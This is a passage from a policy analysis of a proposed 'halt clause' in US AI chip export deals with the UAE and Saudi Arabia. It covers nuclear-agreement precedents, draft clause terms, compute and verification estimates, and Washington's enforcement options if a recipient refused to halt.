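Tarapur also shows that a supplier can lose other protections by cutting off a customer. If G42 ignored a halt and Washington stopped selling it chips in response, G42 might see less reason to keep screening its Chinese customers. The UAE's nuclear agreement deals with this problem by keeping the main duties in force after supply ends.

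### The Additional Protocol as a condition of supply

The IAEA's standard inspections focus on the nuclear material and sites that a country declares. Secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea exposed the weakness of this approach, and in 1997 the agency finalised the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Each country decides whether to accept it. Many had signed their basic inspection agreements long before, so for them the protocol was a new demand.

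The United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting countries with common guidelines for nuclear sales, in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. After Iran's and Libya's nuclear activities came to light in 2003 and 2004, the United States asked the group to require the Additional Protocol before its members transferred anything nuclear to a country. The members accepted much less, according to Nephew's *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Their guidelines tie the protocol only to enrichment and reprocessing technology, and use the word "should".

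The guidelines also allow a regional inspection system as a temporary alternative. That exception suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's sites and had not accepted the protocol. Both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so the United States could not outvote them.

The group had agreed on a stricter rule in 1992, when it made new supply conditional on inspections of all of a recipient country's nuclear material. Members exempted contracts they had already signed, which avoided another dispute like Tarapur but left some old deals outside the rule for years.

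The United States had more success with a single customer, the UAE. Under their 2009 agreement, the United States would not license nuclear exports until the UAE had brought the Additional Protocol into force, which it did in December 2010. Because the UAE had to act before it received any exports, Washington never had to threaten to withdraw them. The IAEA's board had approved the text of the UAE's protocol two months before the agreement was signed, so the UAE knew what inspectors would be able to ask for.

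Saudi Arabia began negotiating a 123 agreement with the Obama administration in 2012 but resisted accepting the protocol, which was still a point of disagreement under Trump and Biden. In a defence act for 2020, Congress barred the president from submitting a document required for a 123 agreement with any country that had not accepted the protocol, but let him waive the restriction by sending a report. Trump sent one for Saudi Arabia around 24 November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association.

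The two governments agreed on their own inspection arrangement instead of the protocol. The Arms Control Association thinks it covers only the limited number of sites where the two countries cooperate. If so, inspectors would have less power to look for a secret site elsewhere in the kingdom.

A halt clause would not need a large group's consent in the same way, because the United States alone controls the supply of most advanced chips. But Saudi Arabia has seen that a customer can wait for an administration that will waive a condition.

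### The F-35 talks

In November 2020, shortly after the UAE recognised Israel, the Trump administration told Congress it planned to sell the UAE up to 50 F-35 stealth fighters for about $10.4 billion. The UAE reportedly signed the purchase documents on 20 January 2021, just before President Biden took office.

Biden's officials reviewed the sale and decided in April to go ahead, but kept negotiating over the UAE's obligations before, during and after delivery. They reportedly wanted limits on how and where the UAE could use the aircraft, and protection against Chinese spying. Huawei's role in the UAE's mobile network was a particular concern. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and the balance of costs and benefits.

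The draft terms are not public, so it is hard to tell which demand mattered most. The UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France earlier that month. Emirati officials presented the Rafales as an addition to the F-35s, but the order must have made it easier to walk away from the F-35 deal.

Of the four cases, this is the most discouraging for a halt clause. The UAE gave up technology it wanted, at least partly because the supplier would have kept some control over it after delivery. A halt clause would also restrict the use of goods the UAE had bought. But limits on a fighter affect how a country defends itself, while a halt would affect only the largest training runs and would apply to other countries as well. G42 later removed its Huawei equipment to keep access to American technology, so Emirati resistance to such demands has varied with what was at stake.

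Saudi Arabia may now get the F-35 first. The White House announced in November 2025 that Trump had approved future deliveries to the kingdom, as part of the visit described in SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia & United States Sign Civil Nuclear Cooperation Deal*.

| Case | Agreed at the start | Added or sought later | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE nuclear agreement | No enrichment or reprocessing, and the Additional Protocol before exports | The ban itself, between the first and second signatures | The UAE accepted | The ban matched its own policy |
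| Tarapur | Inspections of American fuel | Inspections of all peaceful sites | India refused and France supplied the fuel | India had a thirty-year supply promise and held the used fuel |
| Additional Protocol | Basic IAEA inspections | The protocol as a condition of all supply | Suppliers adopted a narrower rule | Some suppliers had not accepted the protocol themselves |
| F-35 sale to the UAE | Purchase documents of January 2021 | Reported limits on use and on Chinese technology | The UAE suspended the talks | Sovereignty and cost, by the UAE's account |

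### Where chips differ

A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, which gave the United States a regular chance to put pressure on India. An F-35 also depends on American spare parts and software. A chip mostly needs electricity and cooling, and the Gulf companies have their own supplies of both. If the United States stopped exports, the chips already in Abu Dhabi could keep training models. But chips age much faster than reactors, and their owners would want to replace them within a few years.

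The right to demand goods back would also achieve less with chips than with nuclear equipment. Under the 2009 agreement, the United States can reclaim the plutonium made with its equipment as well as the equipment itself. A company that had finished a forbidden training run could return every chip and keep a copy of the model, so for a halt to work, the recipient would have to stop before the run was complete.

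Nuclear agreements also involve fewer parties. Governments sign them, and state-owned companies usually run the plants. In a Gulf data centre, the owner, the operator and the customer who starts a training run might be three companies from different countries, and a government that had promised to halt training would have to control all of them.

The hardest difference to deal with is that outsiders can't easily see what a chip is doing. The UAE isn't allowed to have a uranium enrichment plant, so an inspector who finds one there has found a breach. Where a country may enrich uranium up to a limit, inspectors can weigh the material and take samples to measure how far it has been enriched. A data centre would still be legal during a training halt, so inspectors would depend largely on electronic records of what its chips were doing, and the operator might be able to alter those records.

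The UAE has at least agreed in principle to intrusive American checks. If the IAEA stopped inspecting its nuclear sites, the 2009 agreement would let the United States review the design of facilities, demand records and install measuring devices. The United States could also send inspectors, subject to the UAE's reasonable approval, to every place they needed to see to account for the nuclear material. Negotiators could ask for similar rights in data centres, but American inspectors would have no experience with chips to match the IAEA's decades of nuclear inspections.

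## What would a workable halt clause say?

A workable halt clause would probably take effect once the United States and China had both put binding limits on their own AI training. It would stop a Gulf site's largest training runs but let the site keep serving users, and it would require records from the day the chips arrived. Nobody appears to have publicly proposed such a clause for chip exports, but its drafters could borrow from several related proposals.

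### The closest proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal, a full draft agreement with commentary. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is below the training compute of some models already in use in 2025, to leave a margin for better training methods. G42's 35,000 approved GB300s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours.

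The draft would also require members to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, or about six GB300s, in a declared and monitored site. Members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. If the UAE stayed out, it would lose its supply, but it would have made no promise about the chips it already had unless its export deal included a halt clause.

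Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could take now, including tracking chips, developing hardware that can report how a chip is used, and keeping export controls flexible. They don't list a halt term in chip sales. They also sketch a gradual route to the agreement, in which the United States and China first issue a joint declaration, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. Gulf chip sales could well continue during those early stages, which would be a good time to add the clause.

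Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that countries could import advanced chips only if a new international agency had certified their AI rules. If the agency added a training halt to its requirements, importers would have to adopt it to keep their supply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide export regime for chips as part of a "pause button" for AI. The regime would penalize buyers who used the chips differently from how they had declared.

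The bill in Congress closest to a halt clause is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to countries without safeguards like those it would require in the US, such as government review of AI products before release. The sponsors want to stop a global race, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). But the required safeguards don't include a training halt, so a country could meet them and still train models of any size.

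A second Sanders bill, which his office summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would make it US policy to use international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. A halt clause would fit that policy, but the summary doesn't propose one. Neither bill has become law.

### Four possible triggers

A halt clause needs to specify an event that starts the duty to halt training, and the recipient must be able to tell whether that event has happened. The recipient will also want some protection against a government that triggers the clause for its own advantage, and will want American companies to face the same limit.

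A US regulation would be the clearest trigger. BIS could publish the limit and the starting date, so G42 and Humain would know that day what they had to do. But Washington could also unilaterally declare a halt that applied only to foreign owners of American chips, while OpenAI and Google kept training. BIS mainly controls exports, so even an administration that wanted to treat everyone alike would probably need a separate law to stop training in the United States.

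A trigger that required a treaty to be in force would be much harder for one government to abuse, but no halt treaty exists yet for the clause to name, and ratification can take years. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force, because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Governments might also start a halt with a political declaration, which would not trigger the clause.

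The clause could instead take effect once listed states, including the United States and China, have joined a halt in any legal form. The drafters would need to define "joined", because two presidents might announce a halt months before their companies had to obey it, or announce different limits. The clause should therefore require each listed country to have a binding domestic limit in force. The drafters could list more countries, such as Britain or France, to make the halt more representative, but any of them could then keep the clause from taking effect by staying out.

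Equal limits would still favour the countries that are ahead. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The owners of these models could keep using them during a halt, but a newcomer could not train an equivalent. The United States and China might choose a limit partly to keep this advantage. But they would have to give up larger models themselves, which makes a purely commercial bargain less likely.

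An independent body could also start the duty, either by finding that AI had become too dangerous or by confirming that the listed states had begun a halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considered having a council of experts end a halt by deciding when the danger had passed. Finke expects that governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter most and how cautious to be. Governments would probably also disagree with such a body about whether the danger had begun. Confirming that two laws are in force would be much easier, but no body exists yet to do it.

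| Trigger | Clarity | Could one government abuse it? | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation | High | Yes, easily | Only if American companies must stop too |
| Named treaty in force | High, once there is a treaty | Hard to trigger alone, but one state might block it | Good, if the treaty binds the leading states |
| Halt joined by listed states, including the United States and China | Good, if each must have a binding domestic limit | Not alone, though the two leaders could act together | Same limit, but the leaders keep their larger models |
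| Finding by an independent body | Good for a finding about laws, poor for one about danger | Less easily, if several governments appoint the members | Good, if the body applies one test to everyone |

A halt clause would probably work best if the recipient's duty to halt depended on binding limits in both the United States and China, and BIS then published a notice with the limit and the date. If the recipient doubted that both countries were applying their limits, a small panel of experts could decide whether they were.

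### What would stop, and what could continue?

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, including later refinement of a finished model. A narrower definition would let a developer keep improving an existing model without limit. The draft agreement sets the limit for refining older models at a tenth of the limit for new ones.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well. Producing the answers can take most of the computing, and it looks much like serving users. The clause should count this computing as well as the adjustments, or a company could carry out a very large run and report a small one. It should also count work on the same model at other sites, so that a company can't split a forbidden run between Abu Dhabi and somewhere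 else.

A recipient would want to know the worst case before it signed, so the clause should set a minimum training run size below which it never applies. G42 could more easily accept a clause with a minimum of 10^26 FLOP, but it could then ignore most of a halt set at 10^24 FLOP. A minimum of 10^24 FLOP would cover the draft agreement's limit for new models.

Any fixed compute threshold would become less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Under the draft agreement, officials could lower the limits, and members would restrict research into more efficient training. A chip deal isn't a good way to control research, so the two sides would need to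 review the threshold every year or two.

Everything else could continue, including scientific computing. The draft agreement also lets officials approve larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Gulf companies should be able to use any exemption that American companies get.

### Notice, inspection and exit

The clause should freeze the largest training runs immediately, because an ordinary notice period would give a company time to finish the run that the halt was meant to prevent. It should allow extra time only for paperwork and inspections. The draft agreement, for example, would give its members 120 days to declare their chips and gather them in monitored sites.

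Reporting should begin when the chips arrive. Inspectors would then know how many chips a site had and how it normally used them before anyone had a reason to hide a training run. Under the draft agreement, members would update their chip registers at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and report medium-sized runs before starting them. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips.

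Agreeing on the inspectors would be harder. Scher and colleagues would have American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs in person. US security terms in Abu Dhabi have largely been meant to keep China away from the chips, but China would still want evidence that the Gulf was observing the halt. Both governments might accept inspectors from a third country. The draft agreement also allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits at sensitive sites.

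The clause also needs to specify when the halt ends. Finke examined eight sets of arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none had terms for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered members that wanted to leave early. Finke also graded several ways to relax a limit on AI training. A fixed end date is easy to check but a poor guide to whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations would be a better guide, though harder to judge.

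Finke therefore recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A member could also leave with four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as a country outside the halt getting enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build.

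Finke assumes that the members would be the NATO countries and China, so the UAE and Saudi Arabia could be the outsiders that worry them. Without such outsiders, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. Halt clauses in the Gulf chip deals could therefore make the halt more stable by removing one reason for the United States or China to withdraw.

Scher and colleagues would require a departing member to give a year's notice and to remove its larger groups of chips or make them unusable. A Gulf recipient should have a similarly narrow right to leave. A promise to halt would be weak if G42 could leave and keep chips that can perform more than 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The company should be free to resume training if the United States or China abandons the halt, but otherwise it should have to give up the chips first. A five-year limit would assure G42 that its duty wasn't permanent.

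In return, the recipient could get continued use of its chips and a presumption that it can buy more, as members do under the draft agreement. The United States could also promise not to set a stricter limit for Gulf companies than for its own.

### An illustrative clause

The following text is the author's own illustration. No government or company has proposed it.

1. The duties in paragraphs 3 and 6 begin when the United States and China each have a binding limit on domestic AI training in force and BIS has published a notice stating the halt limit.
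2. The halt limit is the higher of the two domestic limits, and at least 10^24 FLOP. For further training of a model completed before the notice, the limit is one tenth of that figure.
3. From the date of the notice, the Recipient shall not carry out or host any part of a training run beyond the halt limit. It shall stop a run that is already over the limit within 72 hours. A run includes all computing used to train the same model, at any site, before or after the notice, including answers the model generates for its own training.
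4. The Recipient may serve users with existing models, carry out smaller training runs, and use any exemption open to American companies.
5. From the first delivery, the Recipient shall keep a register of its chips and of every training run above 10^22 FLOP. It shall admit agreed inspectors within 24 hours of a request.
6. If inspectors cannot confirm that a group of chips is within the limit, the Recipient shall disconnect that group from the others. If they still cannot confirm it, the Recipient shall switch the group off until they can.
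7. The duties in paragraphs 3 and 6 end when either country stops applying its domestic limit, or five years after the notice. If the parties disagree about whether a country is applying its limit, a panel of three experts shall decide within 14 days. Each side shall choose one expert, and those two shall choose the third.
8. While the Recipient complies, the United States shall presume approval for replacement chips and shall not apply a stricter limit to the Recipient than to American companies.
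9. This clause covers every chip delivered under the agreement for as long as the Recipient holds it, even if such chips no longer need an export licence. The Recipient may withdraw early only by giving up the chips.

Paragraph 9 would not work if the clause appeared only in a licence, because licence conditions can end when the licence requirement does. The parties would also need to put the clause in a contract or an agreement between governments.

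### Applying the clause to a Gulf site

Suppose G42 has a site with 35,000 GB300s. It is using 20,000 of them to train a new model and 15,000 to answer users' questions. The United States and China both set their limits at 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of full speed, the training chips do about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day. When BIS publishes its notice, the run is 40 days old and has used 6.9 × 10^25 of a planned 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

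If the clause only required 30 days' notice, G42 could move all 35,000 chips to the run and reach about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP before the halt began. Under paragraph 3, it has to stop at 10^26 FLOP, which the 20,000 training chips reach after another 18 days. G42 can deploy the half-trained model, but it would be sensible to stop training a little early, because any refinement of the model counts towards the same total.

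The other 15,000 chips keep serving users throughout the halt. G42 can move the 20,000 idle chips to the same work or rent them out for small training runs. If a hospital uses 10^21 FLOP to adapt an existing model, G42 doesn't need to list the run in its register.

A larger customer might be harder to monitor because it could split a training run across several sites. Suppose a European company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, divided equally among a site in Abu Dhabi and two elsewhere. G42's records would show only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the limit, although the whole run would exceed it. G42 would have to ask customers to declare the total size of each run, and would struggle to check their answers.

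Most of the site's chips would still be in use during the halt, and inspectors would have to find out whether any of them were contributing to a forbidden run.

### What could existing records show?

An inspector could answer only part of that question from the security records G42 already keeps. Its access logs and customer checks could reveal an unauthorised visitor or a hidden Chinese customer, but not what an approved customer was computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the same gap in export controls generally, which assume that somebody can check how a chip is used after its sale but do not themselves provide a way to do so.

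A reliable record of total computing, which G42 has said it plans to build, would help more. If a site did less than 10^26 FLOP in total, nobody could have completed a run of that size there. But 35,000 GB300s working at 40% of full speed would do about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, 11 times the limit. Inspectors would need to identify about 91% of that computing as permitted work to rule out a hidden run over the limit that year, or more than 99.9% if the limit were 10^24 FLOP.

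*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this method "compute accounting". In practice, inspectors would need to do better than these percentages, because a company could spread a hidden run over several years or combine unexplained computing from several sites. A low limit would prevent more training but leave inspectors very little room for error.

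### How could inspectors tell training from serving?

Training and serving differ most clearly in how the chips communicate. Thousands of chips training a model together repeatedly exchange large sets of corrections to its internal numbers. Serving users takes far less data, because the groups of chips running separate copies of a model mostly receive questions and send back text.

Scher and Thiergart therefore consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Chips within a small group, of 128 in their example, could still exchange data quickly, but links between groups would be only fast enough to carry text. A GB300 server contains 72 chips. If G42 isolated each server in this way, one server would take about 44 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run, but only a little over five months to complete a 10^24 FLOP run. This method too would therefore work much better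 with a high limit on training compute.

Engineers could probably limit the connections with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see customers' code. But researchers are developing ways for distant chips to train a model together with less communication. Very large models may also need more than one server to answer users, in which case G42 would need larger groups.

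Inspectors could also check a sample of the site's declared work by running it again and comparing the results. To do this, they would need customers' code and data, and a separate data centre that all sides trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could reliably identify training from power use if a government was trying to hide it, although temporary access to the code would help.

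Another option is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the work the operator had declared and report whether they matched, without revealing the contents. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms. They expected it would take another two to five years to develop ones that could withstand a capable government.

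Gulf companies might welcome this technology. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), many chip users in countries under US export restrictions would want a way to prove they were meeting their licence conditions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests that the United States could encourage its adoption by tightening controls only on chips that lack such security features.

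| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Where the chips are | Ready now, if inspectors can enter the site | Scher and Thiergart |
| Interviews and reports from staff | Whether anyone knows of a hidden run | Ready now, though staff need protection from retaliation | Scher and Thiergart; Scher and colleagues |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train one large model together | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
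| Rerunning declared work | Whether the operator's declarations are accurate | Needs a data centre that all sides trust | Scher and Thiergart |
| Measurements of power use | Rough signs of what the chips are doing | Needs more research | Scher and Thiergart |
| Secure processors beside the chips | Whether the work matches the declaration, without revealing it | Two to five years away in late 2025 | Scher and colleagues |

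If a halt began soon, inspectors at a Gulf site would probably have to rely on isolated servers, with cameras and regular visits to make sure nobody reconnected them. G42 could install the cameras and suitable network equipment before any halt was agreed. It would have a commercial reason to do so, because both the draft agreement and the illustrative clause would require a site that could not satisfy its inspectors to switch off chips, including those serving its users.

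## What could the United States do if a recipient refused to halt?

The United States could stop shipping chips to a recipient within days, but the recipient could finish a very large training run within weeks on the chips it already had. Washington could end such a run quickly only if an American company operated the machines or the Gulf government was willing to help.

A cut-off doesn't affect installed chips, which run on local electricity and cooling and already have their software.

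### How long would a forbidden run take?

G42 and Humain may each buy up to 35,000 GB300s under their 2025 approvals. Nvidia advertises 360 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second for a server with 72 of these chips, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. That speed appears to depend on a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation, which developers rarely use to train large models. Without the shortcut a chip is half as fast, which matches the 2.5 × 10^15 in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Chips also spend part of a training run waiting for data from one another, so 40% of full speed is a reasonable assumption. The sum is then:

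- 35,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 FLOP ÷ 3.5 × 10^19 = about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

The run would take about 17 days if the developer could use 8-bit numbers throughout, since SemiAnalysis lists twice the speed for them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui 2025) examined two and a half years of chip errors on a large AI system and projected that bigger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. If G42 had to keep spares equal to 20% of the chips in use, the run would take about 40 days.

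The United States would have much less time to respond at larger sites. At SemiAnalysis' figure of 2.12 kilowatts per chip, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus could power about 94,000 GB300s, which could complete the same run in 12 days. The full 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster would need two and a half days.

A fleet of chips that seems safe for other purposes can therefore be too large if the aim is to enforce a halt. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) considered exports of tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States. Either company's 35,000 chips would fall within that range.

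### How quickly would the chips wear out?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat of refusing future licences Washington's strongest tool, because owners need to replace AI chips every three to five years. The strength of that threat depends largely on whether the chips stop working by then or are just no longer worth running.

Evidence on how quickly chips fail varies widely, even for a single machine. Titan, an American supercomputer, ran 18,688 Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Titan's average time to failure of about 2.8 years to estimate a failure rate of 0.3 a year, or about a quarter of the remaining chips each year. But Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, points out that more than 95% of the chips in Titan's best-cooled section survived for three years. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud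 business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

The table applies both failure rates to 35,000 GB300s with no replacements. The low rate is based on the assumption that 5% of the chips fail over three years and that failures continue at the same pace.

| Years after the last delivery | Chips left, high failure rate | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Chips left, low failure rate | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
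|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | 33 days | 35,000 | 33 days |
| 1 | 25,900 | 45 days | 34,400 | 34 days |
| 3 | 14,200 | 81 days | 33,300 | 35 days |
| 5 | 7,800 | 148 days | 32,100 | 36 days |

Even at the high rate, the chips could complete about 28 runs of 10^26 FLOP in the first five years, compared with about 53 at the low rate.

Chips usually become outdated before they fail. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at five chip designs from the past decade and found that developers stopped using them for the largest training runs a median of 3.9 years after release. The GB300 came out in 2025, so if it follows that pattern, developers would stop using it for the largest runs around 2029. One reason chips become outdated, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), is that new chips do more work for the same electricity, so an owner with a limited power supply can earn more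 by replacing old ones.

But a recipient that was cut off could not replace its old chips with new American ones, so it would have good reason to keep the old ones running, especially if its government wanted the model for reasons other than profit. It would also fall behind more slowly than usual, because the countries observing the halt would have stopped their own largest training runs.

Better training methods could more than make up for failed chips. If methods improved threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the 14,200 chips left after three years at the high failure rate would be about 11 times as effective for training as the original fleet was at the start. Progress might slow during a halt, however.

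A cut-off therefore does the most harm to a recipient that still wants to grow. Humain has approval for about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it plans to buy, and the finished buildings in Abu Dhabi can use 4% of the campus's planned power. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would lose most of their planned AI capacity if supply stopped now, but might lose much less if it stopped in five years.

### What else could Washington do?

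BIS could withdraw G42's approval or Humain's licence without notice, and new shipments would stop within days. American chipmakers would lose large sales, and cutting off G42 could also hurt OpenAI and Oracle, which are relying on G42 to finish Stargate. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* warns that the Gulf states could respond to a dispute by freezing payments, turning back to Chinese suppliers or trying to seize the chips.

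Chinese suppliers may not be much help to a recipient that refused to halt. In 2025 Just Security expected China's production of AI chips to fall short of its own demand, and the first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips. Under a clause like the one proposed above, China would also have agreed to the halt. At Tarapur, by contrast, India found a substitute supplier with US approval.

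**Servicing and software** would give Washington some influence over installed chips. Nvidia sells a version of the GB300 server with Mission Control, which manages the data centre's work, and three years of hardware and software support. If the recipient's refusal violated the EAR, American companies could not service the chips without permission. They could stop sending parts and updates within days and would lose little more than service income. The effect would build slowly, though, because even at the high failure rate, G42 would lose fewer than 3% of its chips during a 33-day run. It could also keep spare parts, and it wouldn't need new software to finish a run already working.

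Washington could also fine the company. A civil fine for breaking export rules can reach twice the value of the transaction, which could be billions of dollars for 35,000 GB300s. A 33-day run on those chips would cost far less, about $64 million at SemiAnalysis' estimate of $2.31 an hour to own and operate each chip. But a contested fine could take months or years, and the government might struggle to collect it from a company whose main assets are in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. It could collect more easily from Emirati investments in American data centres, if the company in breach owned them.

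Sanctions could work faster, because the Treasury can freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it on the day it announces the measure, provided it has a legal basis. BIS could also put the company on the Entity List, which would restrict its access to American goods in general. These measures would seriously damage G42 or Humain, but also the American companies that invest in them, rent from them or sell to them. The United States might hesitate to use these measures if it expected to need Gulf cooperation again.

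Contract remedies would require less of Washington but would generally be slower. If Microsoft took G42 to arbitration under the IGAA, an order could take anything from weeks, if it were an emergency order, to more than a year. Humain has no known agreement of this kind. A supplier whose contract allowed it to suspend service could do so at once, but that would not stop the installed chips either.

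Diplomatic pressure could be the fastest option or the slowest. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest that Washington could use chip supply to seek unrelated concessions, such as better military access or an end to joint exercises with China, but they warn that linking many issues in one negotiation has costs as well as benefits. Washington could also threaten to hold back arms or nuclear technology to secure a halt. A Gulf ruler could order the training run to stop the same day, or he could wait, knowing that Washington would be putting its military access and Gulf investment at risk.

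### Who could switch the machines off?

A cluster's operator can end a training run in minutes by stopping the job or cutting off the customer's access. The table updates Chavez's October 2025 comparison of the main projects.

| Site | Who runs the chips? | Who controls the buildings? | Washington's most direct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud in the UAE | Microsoft | G42 | Make Microsoft end the run |
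| Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle are expected to run the AI systems | G42 | Make the American operators end the run |
| AWS–Humain AI Zone | AWS, with Humain running its own language models there | Not disclosed | Make AWS cut off Humain's access |
| Humain's Nvidia clusters | Humain | Humain | Refuse new licences and restrict servicing |
| G42's own clusters | G42 | G42 | End licence-free access and restrict servicing |

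The July 2026 rule weakened Washington's hold on G42's own clusters but not on Humain's, which still need licences for new chips.

Washington's influence over American operators would also depend on how Congress wrote the law imposing the halt. A law that limited training only in the United States might not cover Microsoft's work in Abu Dhabi, and BIS has no general power to forbid Americans to train models abroad. Congress would need to extend the limit to American companies' foreign sites, preferably before the halt began. Microsoft would then have strong reasons to obey within hours, since most of its business and many of its executives are in the United States.

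Microsoft would still have to know that a customer was breaking the limit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that American companies have limited knowledge of how customers use their chips. But they think US officials have more tools when an American company is responsible, and suggest that large Gulf shipments could go to subsidiaries of American firms or to joint ventures with them. American companies would get about four-fifths of the chips expected in the UAE under the 2025 plan, but G42's share would be enough for several 10^26 FLOP training runs a year.

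Physical control of the data center could matter more than control of its software. If the UAE supported the halt, it could end a training run immediately by cutting the electricity to any cluster in the country. If it opposed the halt, it could keep the power on, keep American staff out and try to take over the machines there. An American operator could lock its accounts and erase its software before losing access, but it could not take tens of thousands of chips out of the country in time.

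The host government would then have to make the machines work. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think that nationalising several companies' data centres and combining them for one model would not be straightforward. The new operators would need to reinstall software, replace security keys and perhaps rebuild the network between clusters. That could take weeks or months, and American engineers would probably refuse to help. Equipment on one campus that a single Gulf company already owned would be easier to combine. Just Security describes a fear that a single national project could end up with all the chips on the Abu Dhabi site, especially if G42 owned the whole cluster and the American companies only rented parts of it.

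Splitting the campus into separate clusters would make this harder. Some commentators have also proposed "data embassies", which would put data stored in a Gulf data centre under American jurisdiction. This would strengthen Washington's legal position in a dispute, but Emirati guards would still control physical access to the site.

### What would location checks add?

Congress is considering whether to require technology that shows where exported chips are. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, said it passed its House committee unanimously (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026). In November, a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill included similar requirements (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip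 export limits intensify*, 2026). The White House had not taken a public position.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a feature of the chip or its software, or a physical measure such as an on-site audit. Chips already in the Gulf would probably fall outside the requirement unless someone transferred them again.

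The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him, though never in writing, that they could track the chips.

The most promising way to check a chip's location is a "ping". A server in a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than about 1,500 kilometres away. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown University, recommends combining pings with physical inspections. It judges the cost feasible but not trivial. It expects the system to produce useful leads on smuggling,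 but says the system's supporters have paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

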